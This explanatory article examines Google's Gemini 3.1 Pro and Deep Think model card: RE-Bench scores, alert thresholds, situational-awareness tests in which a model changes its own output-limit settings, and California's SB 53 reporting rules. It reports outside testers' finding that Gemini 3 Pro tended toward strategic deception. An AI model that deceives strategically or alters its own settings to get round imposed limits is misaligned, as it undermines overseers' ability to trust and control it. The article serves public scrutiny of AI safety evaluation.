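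The AI research tests come from RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that take skilled people several hours. In a task to speed up a program that further trains a language model, Deep Think cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its average RE-Bench score of 1.27 was above the human solutions' score but below the alert threshold, whose value isn't in the model card. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the threshold in November, but in the February card it described Deep Think's score only as below it.

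The card gives no RE-Bench score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so it is unknown how much of that gain comes from Deep Think. The card compares the same model with and without Deep Think only for cyberattacks.

The clearest change was in situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use the details of its own set-up. In one test, a settings file limits how much text the model can write at a time, and the model has to notice the limit and change its own settings to complete a task that needs a longer answer. Deep Think solved this test and two others almost every time, and no earlier model had solved any of the three consistently. Google decided that Deep Think was still below the alert threshold because its results on the other tests were uneven.

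Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. By February, situational awareness had improved but stealth hadn't, which weakens that reassurance. Google DeepMind (2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that test its models, but it's unclear from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card whether any outside group tested the new model.

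### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may put all this in a model card.

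The law sets no size threshold for a substantial change, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. The report was due by 12 February if the February upgrade counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the duty began only with the general release of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, the report was due by that date.

Neither Calvin nor thezvi accused Google of breaking the law in these criticisms. Google's model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't list how much computation went into training, so readers can't tell from them whether either model meets the law's definition.
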